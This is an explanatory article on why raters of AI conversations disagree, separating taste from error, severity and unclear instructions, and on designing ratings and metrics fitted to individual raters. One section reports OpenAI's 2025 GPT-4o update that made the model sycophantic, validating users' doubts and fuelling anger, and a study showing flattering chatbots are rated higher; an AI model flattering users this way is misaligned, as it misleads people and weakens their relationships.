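# Personal taste as a source of disagreement in dialogue ratings, and metrics fitted to individual raters

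## How conversations with AI are rated, and what averaging assumes

Dialogue evaluation measures how good a conversation with an AI system was, mostly by asking people. Each rater gives a conversation or a single reply a numerical score, and researchers combine the scores of several raters into a result for the system. Raters of the same conversation often disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from taste, which is the stable part of a rater's judgement of particular dialogues that other raters do not share. Because asking people is slow and expensive, researchers also build automatic metrics, which are programs that predict a rater's score. Most are universal metrics, which give a dialogue the same score no matter who the rater is.

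Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she wants to take up the cello again after fifteen years. The chatbot asks why she stopped. She writes that she moved in with her husband's parents and there was no room to practise. The chatbot asks whether she resented that, and how her husband feels about her starting again. She answers in a few words and asks how long it will take to get her technique back. The chatbot sensibly suggests renting a cello before buying one, playing scales for twenty minutes a day, and expecting a few slow months.

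Two people read this conversation carefully and score it from 1 to 5. Marta gives it a 5 because the chatbot took an interest in the person before giving advice. Owen gives it a 2. He thinks the advice was good but that a program shouldn't ask a stranger about her marriage, and he takes her short answer as a sign that she felt the same way. Neither misread the conversation, but their average score of 3.5 doesn't represent either opinion.

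### Rating formats

A rater can score each reply as it comes or the whole conversation at the end, usually on a numerical (Likert) scale. An overall rating scores general quality, while a sub-rating scores one quality, such as coherence, depth or likability. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) lists ten sub-ratings for whole conversations, including inquisitiveness, or whether the system actively asks the user questions. Marta and Owen would probably both give the cello conversation a 5 for inquisitiveness, but they disagree about whether it is a good thing.

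Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected ratings of 400 conversations with four chatbots on eight qualities. Scoring a whole conversation on all eight took a median of 2.8 minutes, compared with 19.9 minutes for scoring it reply by reply. However, the whole-conversation scores overlapped more, so each one added less information beyond the others. Scoring reply by reply can miss problems that no single reply reveals, such as repetition. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, also cite psychological research in which the beginning and end of a series affect people's overall impression more than the middle does.

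The main alternative to a scale is a pairwise choice, in which the rater sees two conversations, or two candidate replies, and picks one. Smith and colleagues asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", a question they took from *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), which introduced this kind of comparison for whole dialogues. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that an absolute score requires the rater to hold a steady standard from one dialogue to the next, while a choice between two does not. Two researchers who compared 400 pairs for that work agreed very well (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though both had experience with conversational systems and followed the same guidance on what to look for. A pairwise choice removes the problem that one person's 3 is another person's 4, but Marta and Owen would still pick different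 chatbots.

Some raters are interlocutors, who took part in the conversation they are scoring, and others are outsiders, who only read or watch it. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) is a typical recent study with outsiders. Joko paid 109 people to score 467 conversations between users and nine recommendation chatbots. The raters had to pass a quiz on the definitions, and Joko excluded those who agreed too rarely with experts on hidden test questions. Three people scored each item, and if their labels tied, more people scored it until the tie broke. Joko then combined each item's ratings into a consensus, which is the average score or the most common label.

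Even after screening, agreement depended heavily on the question. Individual raters' scores correlated at 0.61 on whether a reply was relevant, but at only 0.24 on whether the chatbot tried to spark the user's interest in something new. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the same screened workforce produced both figures. Differences in taste may explain some of it, but so may a vaguer definition of interest or the coarser scale Joko used for it (three steps instead of four).

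### Automatic metrics and how researchers validate them

Dialogue researchers took their earliest metrics from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that a system's reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. This works poorly for conversation, where two good replies can have little wording in common. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) give an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie, and the reference reply turns the idea down and proposes something active. A reply that agrees and mentions a new film about Turing is also good, but its BLEU score is 0.

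Later metrics used trained models to estimate qualities such as relevance or fluency without a reference. The current standard is the language-model judge, a large language model that receives the conversation and written criteria and returns a score.

Researchers validate a metric by correlating its scores with the consensus of human raters. A correlation measures whether the metric gives high scores to the same dialogues that people do. It is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one rises as the other falls. Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, while Spearman's uses only the order in which each side ranks the dialogues. Neither changes if the metric scores every dialogue a point too high, so a high correlation does not mean that the scores match.

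Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers score replies from 1 to 5. On Twitter conversations, the best metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with their scores, and on technical support chats no metric had a statistically significant correlation. When the volunteers were split into two random halves, the halves' average scores correlated at about 0.95. That figure doesn't prove that the volunteers shared one standard of quality, because some replies were drawn at random from unrelated conversations, and people agree most easily on whether a reply makes sense. The researchers had also removed two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, a filter that excludes careful raters with unusual taste as well as careless ones.

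Language-model judges do much better on ordinary chat. *DRE* (2025) compared metrics on three collections of open-domain dialogue (chat with no set task), and most of those built on language models had correlations above 0.6. Beyond that, the numbers are all over the place:

| Work | What the judge scored | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiTalk* (2026) | Spoken conversations with several parties | 0.84 or higher for the better of two judges |
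| *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) | Emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues | 0.47 |
| *StoryMI* (2026) | Therapeutic dialogues | 0.33 for depth, 0.36 for progress, near zero for empathy and naturalness |

The spread is partly due to what the scores are averaged over. Joko's own metric, which has a small language model score a conversation piece by piece, correlates at about 0.5 with human scores of single replies and dialogues, and at 0.9 with human scores of whole systems. A system's score pools many dialogues and many raters, so individual quirks mostly cancel out, and there are only nine systems to rank.

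It also matters who supplied the human scores. Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, ran a competition for metrics built on small language models. The organisers' own baseline did best, with a correlation of 0.38 on the overall rating and an average of 0.17 across ten scores. The test data came from six students who rated their own conversations, so scores were not averaged across a panel, and any student's habit of marking high or low affected the scores the metrics had to predict. The low correlations therefore reflect the raters as well as the metrics. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), GPT-4o scored how similar two speakers' styles were, and its scores agreed better with outsiders' scores than with the speakers' own.

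### What averaging assumes

Averaging treats each score as the dialogue's one true quality plus the rater's error. If the errors are independent and don't lean high or low overall, they tend to cancel. The average of four raters' scores then has half the typical error of a single score, and the average of sixteen has a quarter.

For some questions this is plainly right. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, gives "Does this image contain a bird?" as an example where a single correct label makes sense, but argues that language often has no such label. For those cases, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models the score as a value that raters share, plus a stable departure specific to the rater and the item, plus error. Hiring more raters reduces the error, which brings the average closer to the mean opinion of whoever is in the pool, but it does not change Owen's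 departure.

A single agreement figure makes it hard to see how often the simple model fails. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a pool of conflicting judgements as the one correct answer. Its data come from software engineering, but the same arithmetic applies to dialogue ratings. Six people had scored 400 commit messages, programmers' short notes on code changes, on a scale from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to 21% of the messages for how well they explained the reason for the change, and to 8.5% for how well they described the change itself. On each question, nearly half the messages received scores at least two points apart. Some of that spread is surely error. Still, a metric that does well on the easy messages can have a respectable overall figure despite performing poorly on the contested ones.

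A panel's average rating can be stable and pass the usual tests of reliability without representing people in general. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each scored. One language-model judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each one's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its agreement with the crowdworkers near zero. This split is not yet evidence of taste, because the experts had seen one another's scores before their second round and the crowdworkers had not, and Narayanan does not identify the cause.

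### Four reasons raters differ

Averaging treats disagreement between raters as the result of mistakes and inattention. A rater skims the cello conversation, misses the questions about the husband and gives it a 4 for the practice plan. The same person might give it a 3 after lunch. This is inconsistency, the part of a score that changes when the same rater judges the same dialogue again. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate such lapses from the answers a rater would stand by after doing the task carefully.

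Unclear instructions lead even careful raters to answer different questions. In the competition that Mendonça and colleagues ran, the survey question for "non-repetition" was "How repetitive was this chatbot?" Unless the ends of the scale are labeled, one student may mean a 5 as praise and another may mean it as a complaint. The remedy is to rewrite the question rather than replace the students. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reports that managers of rating projects still often treat all low agreement as error, and that some rejections have left large numbers of raters unpaid. It also distinguishes cases in which the item lacks the information needed to rate it, as when a rater has to judge whether a chatbot remembered last week's conversation but sees only today's.

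Severity is a rater's habit of scoring everything higher or lower than others do. Two people might rank ten dialogues in exactly the same order, but one scores them from 1 to 3 and the other from 3 to 5. Published lists of the causes of disagreement tend to leave severity out. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes an earlier list of sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, which would have to count harsh scoring as subjectivity, along with real preferences. This is a serious gap for work on taste, because a metric can seem to capture a rater's taste when it has learned only that the rater scores low.

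A rater's disagreement with others reflects taste, such as Owen's dislike of personal questions from a machine, if the rater paid attention, understood the question, would give the same answer next month, and differs from others on this dialogue rather than on all dialogues. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where people had chosen different AI replies to the same request and found many sensible causes, including different views on how long a reply should be and whether the system should have refused. In practice, a single rating combines the four reasons for disagreement, and separating them requires repeated ratings and some arithmetic on their variances.

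The mixture is lost when a metric is trained on consensus scores. A dull conversation that everybody rates 3 or 4 and the cello conversation, with its 5 and its 2, both get a consensus score of 3.5. A metric that predicts 3.5 for both matches the consensus exactly, but its prediction for the cello conversation is 1.5 points away from Marta's rating and from Owen's. Developers who tune a chatbot against that metric cannot learn from it that one user wants more questions and the other wants none. Mehri and colleagues raise the alternative of a personalised metric, an automatic score meant to predict one particular person's judgement, and credit the proposal to a 2014 paper by Dethlefs and colleagues.

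## Deciding which disagreements are matters of taste

Anyone who collects ratings first has to decide, for each quality, whether raters should all give the same answer or each give their own. That decision determines how to write the instructions and how to interpret low agreement. If two raters disagree about whether the chatbot asked personal questions, one of them has misread the conversation. Whether it should have asked them is a matter of taste, and training raters to agree on that removes the differences a personalised metric is supposed to learn.

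### Two kinds of instructions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the two options prescriptive and descriptive. Prescriptive instructions set out one standard for raters to apply, whether or not they agree with it. Under descriptive instructions, raters give their own opinions.

The researchers compared the two on hate speech. They split 60 people at random into three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed only a little better than chance (a kappa of 0.20). The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and its kappa was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its kappa was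 0.15.

In the third result, giving raters a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their personal opinions. This is the most worrying result for dialogue research, because a researcher who defines "coherent" or "engaging" in one line may well be collecting opinions instead of judgments against a shared standard, without intending to.

With prescriptive instructions, every disagreement is a problem to fix, because either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear. The standard is also written down, so other people can dispute it. A company that wants its chatbot to follow one content policy needs such ratings. But somebody has to write guidelines that cover nearly every case and train raters to use them. Röttger and colleagues warn that the result can disregard minority beliefs if the people who hold them had no part in writing the guidelines.

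Descriptive instructions record the range of opinion and let researchers model each rater separately. But researchers can no longer use agreement to check the quality of the ratings, because low agreement could reflect either real differences or carelessness. Representing a whole population also takes dozens or hundreds of raters per item. Röttger and colleagues mention a project that recruited 641 people and could cover only 15 examples. A personalised metric avoids some of this recruitment, since it needs many ratings from one person more than it needs many raters per dialogue.

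Röttger and colleagues criticize projects that never choose between the two styles, because the resulting data neither follow one standard consistently nor show what different people believe. They don't think either style is better in general.

### The case for letting raters differ

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018), in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks*, took up the subject after trying and failing to eliminate disagreement. They wanted guidelines for judging questions about a paragraph of text, like those a computer might generate for a reading test. After three pilot rounds and repeated rewriting, seven people rated a final set and then discussed their differences one by one. Agreement on every criterion was still below 0.67, a common cut-off for discarding data, and the lowest was 0.11.

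The discussions revealed five sources of disagreement. One was taste, as some British raters found "in what city?" awkward and wanted "which". Another was background knowledge, because only people who knew *Doctor Who* could make sense of a scrambled question about how many "Time incarnations" a Lord can have. Raters also brought different assumptions to the text and drew different inferences from it. For example, one rater refused to accept that a book printed in Paris was published there. The last source was attention to detail. Some raters missed that a question had changed the name "Palace of the Four Winds" to "Palace of Four Windows".

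Amidei and colleagues conclude that these differences are part of how people use language, and that guidelines strict enough to remove them would push developers towards unnatural text. They suggest an acceptable range for agreement, because ratings below it are too unreliable and a task that produces agreement above it is probably too constrained to be interesting.

The argument is convincing for "which" and "what" but much less so for the palace. A rater who overlooked "Windows" would presumably change the score if somebody pointed it out. The researchers also cite Sampson and Babarczy, whose two experts still disagreed when applying a 449-page scheme for analysing English grammar. But Sampson and Babarczy attribute the limit on agreement mostly to the difficulty of following a well-defined scheme, which sounds more like error than taste.

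In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) think there is a little room for subjectivity about facts and a great deal about opinions, values and feelings. They oppose proposals to evaluate systems only on items where raters agree, because this raises scores by leaving out the hard part of the task. In dialogue, it would mean dropping the cello conversation and keeping the dull one that everybody rates 3 or 4.

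There is some evidence about how much of the disagreement over chatbot replies is of the legitimate kind. *Diverging Preferences* covers two collections in which several people compared or scored pairs of replies, and raters diverged on which reply was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Three of the researchers then read samples of these cases and assigned causes, often more than one per case:

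| Cause of the disagreement | First collection (MultiPref) | Second collection (HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. However, they did not ask the raters.

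The researchers guessed the causes from reading the replies, and their labels for the causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59). A difference in length is easy to spot, so they can mistake it for the cause of a disagreement that came from haste.

### The case against

Calling a disagreement subjective can also become an excuse for bad questions. If a disagreement goes away when the rating scale changes, it probably wasn't a matter of taste. *RankME* (2018) notes that earlier research tended to blame unreliable ratings on individual preferences, and shows that better experimental design can fix part of the problem. Its method, which combines a continuous scale with direct comparison between outputs, made ratings significantly more reliable and consistent.

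Treating disagreement as taste can also excuse careless work. *Beyond Consensus* cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and other work on raters who pick whatever labels maximise their pay. If a quarter of a rater's answers are unstable, a researcher who treats every departure from the average as a personal perspective will model a lot of noise.

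Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) report in *Agreement is overrated* that most data from human evaluations of generated text fail the usual agreement thresholds. They therefore recommend measuring correlation as well as agreement, which makes sense where raters rank texts alike but differ in severity. But one could equally conclude that most of the data are bad.

Even when individual raters agree little, their average can be reproducible if the panel is large enough. Joko's raters correlated at only 0.24 on whether a chatbot tried to spark the user's interest. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* raters who correlate at *r* has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), which is also the expected correlation between the averages of two such panels. This is about 0.49 for panels of three, so a second team could easily get a different result, but about 0.86 for panels of twenty.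 The sceptics are therefore right about most evaluations, which use two or three raters per item.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Basile and colleagues assume that the task is "properly defined, designed, and carried out", which is what the sceptics doubt. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever attributes disagreement to taste, and to expect them to fix the question before interpreting the disagreement that remains.

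### What trained raters disagreed about

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, give a good example of the disagreement that remains after a careful attempt to reduce it. They had language models play users and chat with eight chatbots in six languages, then selected 600 of the dialogues to cover a wide mix of faults. Ten raters with a background in linguistics marked each of eight faults as present or absent and gave an overall rating. The prescriptive instructions defined each fault and gave examples of when to mark it and when not to.

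Four of the languages had two raters each, and the table averages the raters' results across those four. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for agreement expected by chance.

| Fault | Same answer from both raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 95% | 0.80 |
| Unsafe content | 96% | 0.65 |
| Lack of common sense | 96% | 0.56 |
| Lack of empathy | 93% | 0.45 |
| Incoherence | 80% | 0.42 |
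| Irrelevance | 83% | 0.35 |
| Repetition | 83% | 0.34 |

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most dialogues lack any given fault, so two people who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. The French raters gave the same answer on repetition 97% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.39.

Mendonça and colleagues interviewed several of the raters afterwards and concluded that differences in personal opinion explained all the disagreements. This is plausible for repetition, which the instructions defined partly by whether it "feels unnatural". It is less plausible for incoherence, which mostly meant that the chatbot contradicted itself or forgot what the user had said, because a rater comparing the ninth reply with the second can miss the conflict. People explaining a disagreement afterwards are also more likely to mention their opinions than their lapses, and the raters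 did not score the dialogues again.

Even the high agreement on factual errors was partly due to procedure. Raters could look up the facts, but they had no shared way to check whether a joke was funny.

### Sorting the common criteria

Like inquisitiveness in the cello conversation, most criteria contain one question about what happened and another about how much it matters to the rater. A suggested division for seven common criteria is as follows:

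| Criterion | What a shared standard can settle | What taste may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Whether a claim is false | How far a minor error spoils a good chat |
| Contradiction | Whether two statements conflict | Whether a slip matters in casual talk |
| Safety | Whether a reply breaks a written policy | How much extra caution is welcome |
| Length | Whether the reply leaves out something necessary | How much further detail is pleasant |
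| Interest | Whether the reply adds anything new | Whether the rater cares about it |
| Humour | Whether the reply attempts a joke | Whether it is funny |
| Warmth | Whether the reply acknowledges a feeling | Whether that seems kind or intrusive |

Safety is at the top of the table, where taste matters least, but it is less settled than its position suggests. In one Chinese dialogue from *MEDAL*, a user who has just got her driving licence wants to celebrate, and the chatbot recommends a bar and a cocktail. A human rater and GPT-4.1 disagreed about the dialogue. One called the advice unsafe and scored the dialogue 2, and the other scored it 5. A written policy could settle this, but reasonable people would write different policies.

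Researchers can treat interest as a matter of taste, or they can define it narrowly so that raters agree more, as the USR study of chatbot replies did with a rigid definition of "interesting". Under a narrow definition, the score measures how well a reply fits the definition rather than what a particular rater finds interesting. Basile and colleagues point out that humour often relies on ambiguous wording, so one rater may dislike a joke that another never noticed.

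### A rater who likes flattery

Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister and gives top marks to any chatbot that tells him he was right. If he scores carefully and consistently, and other raters don't share his preference, then it is a matter of taste, but it would still be a mistake to build a chatbot around it.

OpenAI made a similar mistake on a large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the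 model before release seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

Experiments suggest that the users' reaction was typical. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

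This makes flattery a problem for averaging as well as for personalisation. When researchers pool scores, a liking that most raters share raises the average instead of cancelling out. The man with the sister is an extreme case of a common weakness, so replacing his ratings with a panel's would reduce the problem but not remove it.

A better remedy is to ask separately whether he enjoyed the reply and whether it endorsed something it shouldn't have. He can answer the first question himself, but the second needs a shared standard, and his enjoyment is no evidence either way. Warmth can be treated as a matter of taste. In the version of the study published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone separately from sycophancy and found that a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. In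 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly says it will steer the model away from sycophancy for everyone, while letting users choose among several default personalities.

The shared standard also has problems. Cheng and colleagues took some of their scenarios from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. That verdict is only a consensus, and someone who sides with the writer may have thought about it harder than the voters did. Prescriptive guidelines on flattery should therefore define unjustified praise rather than just defer to the majority.

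### A rater who misses an error

In a German dialogue from *MEDAL*, an amateur astronomer asks how to check whether tomorrow night will be clear, and the chatbot recommends the weather app Dark Sky. The rater marked this as a factual error because the app no longer exists. Another careful reader who didn't know that might give the conversation full marks.

Repeating the rating wouldn't expose the problem. The second reader probably still won't know about Dark Sky next month, so her score will be stable, personal and different from other people's, just as it would be if it reflected taste. A personalised metric could learn to predict her score accurately, but she couldn't use it to find out which chatbot gives advice that works.

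A rater's score was a mistake if she would lower it once she knew the relevant facts. If she would keep it because she still found the chatbot good company, any remaining disagreement is a matter of taste.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) turns this idea into a method, using a task in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Raters first gave a label and wrote down their reason. In a second round, they judged whether their own and other raters' reasons made sense. In one example, the researchers counted a "contradiction" label as an error because the rater who gave it no longer accepted their own reason, although other raters did. For matters of taste, the original rater is the right person to ask, since Owen's colleagues can't decide whether he dislikes personal questions.

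The drawback is the time this takes. Each rater spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and another 15 on the second round. *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models generate and validate the explanations. That could help find plain errors, but a model can't determine whether a particular rater stands by a score.

### A short procedure

For each quality, before collecting the full set of ratings:

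1. Write down what the score is for. If every user should get the same behaviour, as with a content policy, use prescriptive instructions. If the aim is to predict what one person will like, use descriptive ones.
2. Split the question if it mixes what happened with how much it matters. Ask "Did the chatbot contradict itself?" separately from "How much did that bother you?"
3. Check facts separately, and decide whether raters should see the results. They should if the score is meant to reflect the quality of the advice. If it is meant to predict how satisfied an ordinary user feels at the time, show them the results only after they have scored.
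4. Try the instructions on a few dozen dialogues and rewrite anything that raters understood in different ways.
5. Take the dialogues on which raters still differ most and ask each rater for a reason. Some days later, show them the reasons and any errors they missed, and ask whether they stand by their scores.
6. Treat the differences that survive as possible taste, and keep every rater's individual scores so that statistical tests can separate taste from severity and inconsistency.

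## Choosing raters and collecting ratings that can reveal taste

Owen gave the cello conversation a 2. Researchers can't tell from that score alone whether he dislikes personal questions, marks everything low or was tired that afternoon. To find out, they need many more scores from him, mostly on dialogues that other people have also scored, and they need him to rate a few dialogues twice. They have to plan for this before rating starts, because no later analysis can recover one person's taste from a handful of scores.

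### What to record

Every score needs a rater identifier that stays the same across sessions. A pseudonym is enough. Without identifiers, a researcher can see that a dialogue got a 5 and a 2, but not that the rater who gave the 2 also marked down a dozen other chatbots for prying. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset with HH, an earlier collection of 169,352 choices between AI replies. Only 115 people made those choices, an average of nearly 1,500 each. That many choices per person would be very useful for studying individuals, but the published data don't link the choices to the people who made them.

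Projects can also lose track of people by accident. In Hazumi, a collection of Japanese conversations with an animated character on a screen, 29 participants who came back for a second conversation received new identifiers. Komatani and Okada (2022), in *Osaka University Multimodal Dialogue Corpus Hazumi: Overview (Online Version)*, describe a file that matches the new identifiers to the old ones. Without it, the returning participants would appear to be new people.

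Raters also need to score many of the same dialogues. If nobody else scores Owen's dialogues, his low average could mean that he is harsh or that he happened to get bad chatbots. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk with 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing. The conversations varied widely, but each had only one rater. The researchers looked for accidental overlap and found groups of conversations with nearly identical openings. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. People who opened the same way still differed in their preferences. However, each person saw replies from up to four of the 21 models, so two people who asked the same question could be scoring different answers.

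Some dialogues should go to the same rater twice. Without repeats, a researcher can't distinguish taste from inconsistency, because both make a rater depart from the panel on a particular dialogue. The delay should be long enough for raters to forget their first score and short enough that their preferences haven't changed. Two to four weeks seems reasonable. Hiding the numeric score, as PRISM did with its 1 to 100 slider, also helps because raters can't repeat a number they never saw. Thirty repeats give a rough idea of one person's consistency. If the true correlation between first and second scores is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.12.

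Raters should give sub-ratings as well as an overall rating. If Owen repeatedly gives dialogues a 5 for inquisitiveness and a 2 overall, a researcher can guess what he objects to. With overall ratings alone, the researcher has to work that out from the transcripts. In PRISM, people gave sub-ratings only for the reply they had liked best at the start of the conversation, so the data contain little about what they disliked about the others. Asking people in advance what they care about is a poor substitute. PRISM's participants were asked this too, and their answers correlated only weakly with their later sub-ratings, although Kirk and colleagues think the conversations, the models or the task design may be partly responsible.

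Finally, attention checks should have answers that don't depend on opinion. "Which instrument does the woman want to play?" is a good check for the cello conversation, because Marta and Owen would both pass. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* used questions with verifiable answers like this. Checks that compare a rater's answers with those of experts or the rest of the panel, like those that Joko and Liu and colleagues used, could exclude Owen. Without any checks, careless answers look like unusual tastes. Zhang and colleagues combined attention tests with human audits of the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Owen can explain his 2, while someone who clicked at random usually can't explain their rating, though a rater could have a chatbot write the explanation.

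### Dialogues that differ enough

Even a good panel can't reveal taste if the dialogues are too alike. If every chatbot in the study asks about the user's marriage, Owen scores them all low, and his taste can't be distinguished from severity.

This can easily happen by accident, because language models resemble one another more than people do. Zhang and colleagues had 15,000 people in five countries choose among replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected replies that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones, and people's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and personal autonomy, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four replies from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included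 a traditional reply. Asking for four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

The added variety made preferences much easier to learn. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies expressed a chosen value better than the original models only about half the time, which is chance. Those fine-tuned on the varied replies did so 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o chose the preferred replies, so the result shows what a model can learn from the data but doesn't measure what any real person likes.

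For dialogue, researchers can vary whatever they expect people to disagree about, for example by telling half the chatbots to ask personal questions and the other half to avoid them. They should then check that the instructions worked. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, the researchers told some chatbots to match the user's way of speaking and others to differ from it. In conversations about emotional experiences, users rated GPT-4o's similarity almost the same under both instructions, with an average of 3.59 when it was told to match them and 3.60 when it was told to differ.

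### How to spend 1,000 ratings

Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 ratings of one chatbot on a five-point scale, and raters' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.55 points because some raters are harsher than others. The error this adds to the chatbot's mean score is 0.55 divided by the square root of the number of raters. It is about 0.25 with five raters who score 200 dialogues each, and 0.04 with 200 raters who score five each. Giving the five raters more dialogues wouldn't reduce this error, because a harsh rater would score the extra dialogues harshly too.

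Suppose the team wants to know whether Owen marks chatbots down for personal questions. For each dialogue, it subtracts the panel's average score from his, then compares the average difference in dialogues that contain such questions with the average in those that don't. If half the dialogues contain them, and the differences within each group have a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the comparison is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of dialogues he scored.

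| Plan | Error in the chatbot's mean from severity | Error in one rater's reaction to personal questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 raters, 200 dialogues each | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 20 raters, 50 each | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 50 raters, 20 each | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 200 raters, 5 each | 0.04 | 0.89 |

If Owen takes off a full point for personal questions, that will be clear from his ratings of 200 dialogues but not from his ratings of five. Five scores aren't even enough to measure his severity, because their average has an error of about 0.45, nearly as large as the typical difference between raters. Only the plan with few raters collects enough ratings from each person to fit a metric well to an individual, but the plan with many raters is much better for measuring how good the chatbot is for people in general. Public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena are closer to the plan with many raters.

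Splitting the budget between two groups gives smaller errors, both for the mean and for individuals, than compromising on 20 raters. The team could have five people score 100 dialogues each and another 100 people score five each. The mean from the large group then has a severity error of about 0.06, and the error for each of the five individuals is 0.20. However, the team learns the tastes of only five people well instead of 20, which is a poor basis for judging how tastes vary among users.

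The error of 0.25 matters less when the same five people score two chatbots, because each rater's severity affects both means equally and cancels out of the difference. But their tastes can still skew the comparison. If three of the five happen to share Owen's dislike of personal questions, an inquisitive chatbot will look worse than it would to most users. Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 10 to 100 people choosing a model for everyone, smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the wider population rated lower.

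In their earlier study, Finch, Finch and Choi measured a median of 2.8 minutes per dialogue. At that rate, one person needs more than nine hours to score 200 dialogues. Spreading the work over several weeks is sensible and also leaves time for the repeats.

### Does it matter which group the raters come from?

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compared four groups of raters on the 400 conversations from that earlier study: 46 students who had held the conversations, eight other students, 32 crowdworkers and three chatbot developers. All four groups followed the same instructions and scored the same eight qualities, but the eight other students and the developers rated only some of the conversations.

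The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality. The researchers calculated agreement within a group from dialogues that two of its members had scored. They could not do this for interlocutors, because each conversation has only one.

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with each other group |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.61 | 0.33 to 0.51 |
| Outside students | 0.46 | 0.27 to 0.51 |
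| Crowdworkers | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Interlocutors | – | 0.23 to 0.34 |

Crowdworkers agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the other raters, so replacing one crowdworker with another changes a dialogue's score about as much as replacing them with a student. This suggests that most of the disagreement is between individuals rather than groups, at least for crowdworkers. The developers agreed with each other much more, but they were three people from one project, and their agreement was measured on only 25 dialogues.

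The choice of group mattered less for comparing chatbots, except when the raters were developers. Finch and colleagues measured the gap between each pair of chatbots in standard deviations. The students' and crowdworkers' gaps usually differed from one another by less than 0.2, but the developers' often differed from everyone else's by more than 0.4. Developers saw especially large differences in grammar, with an average gap of 1.10, compared with 0.43 to 0.58 for the other groups. On overall quality they were close to everyone else (0.43, compared with 0.36 to 0.39). Pairwise choices varied more between groups than ratings did, so Finch and colleagues recommend ratings.

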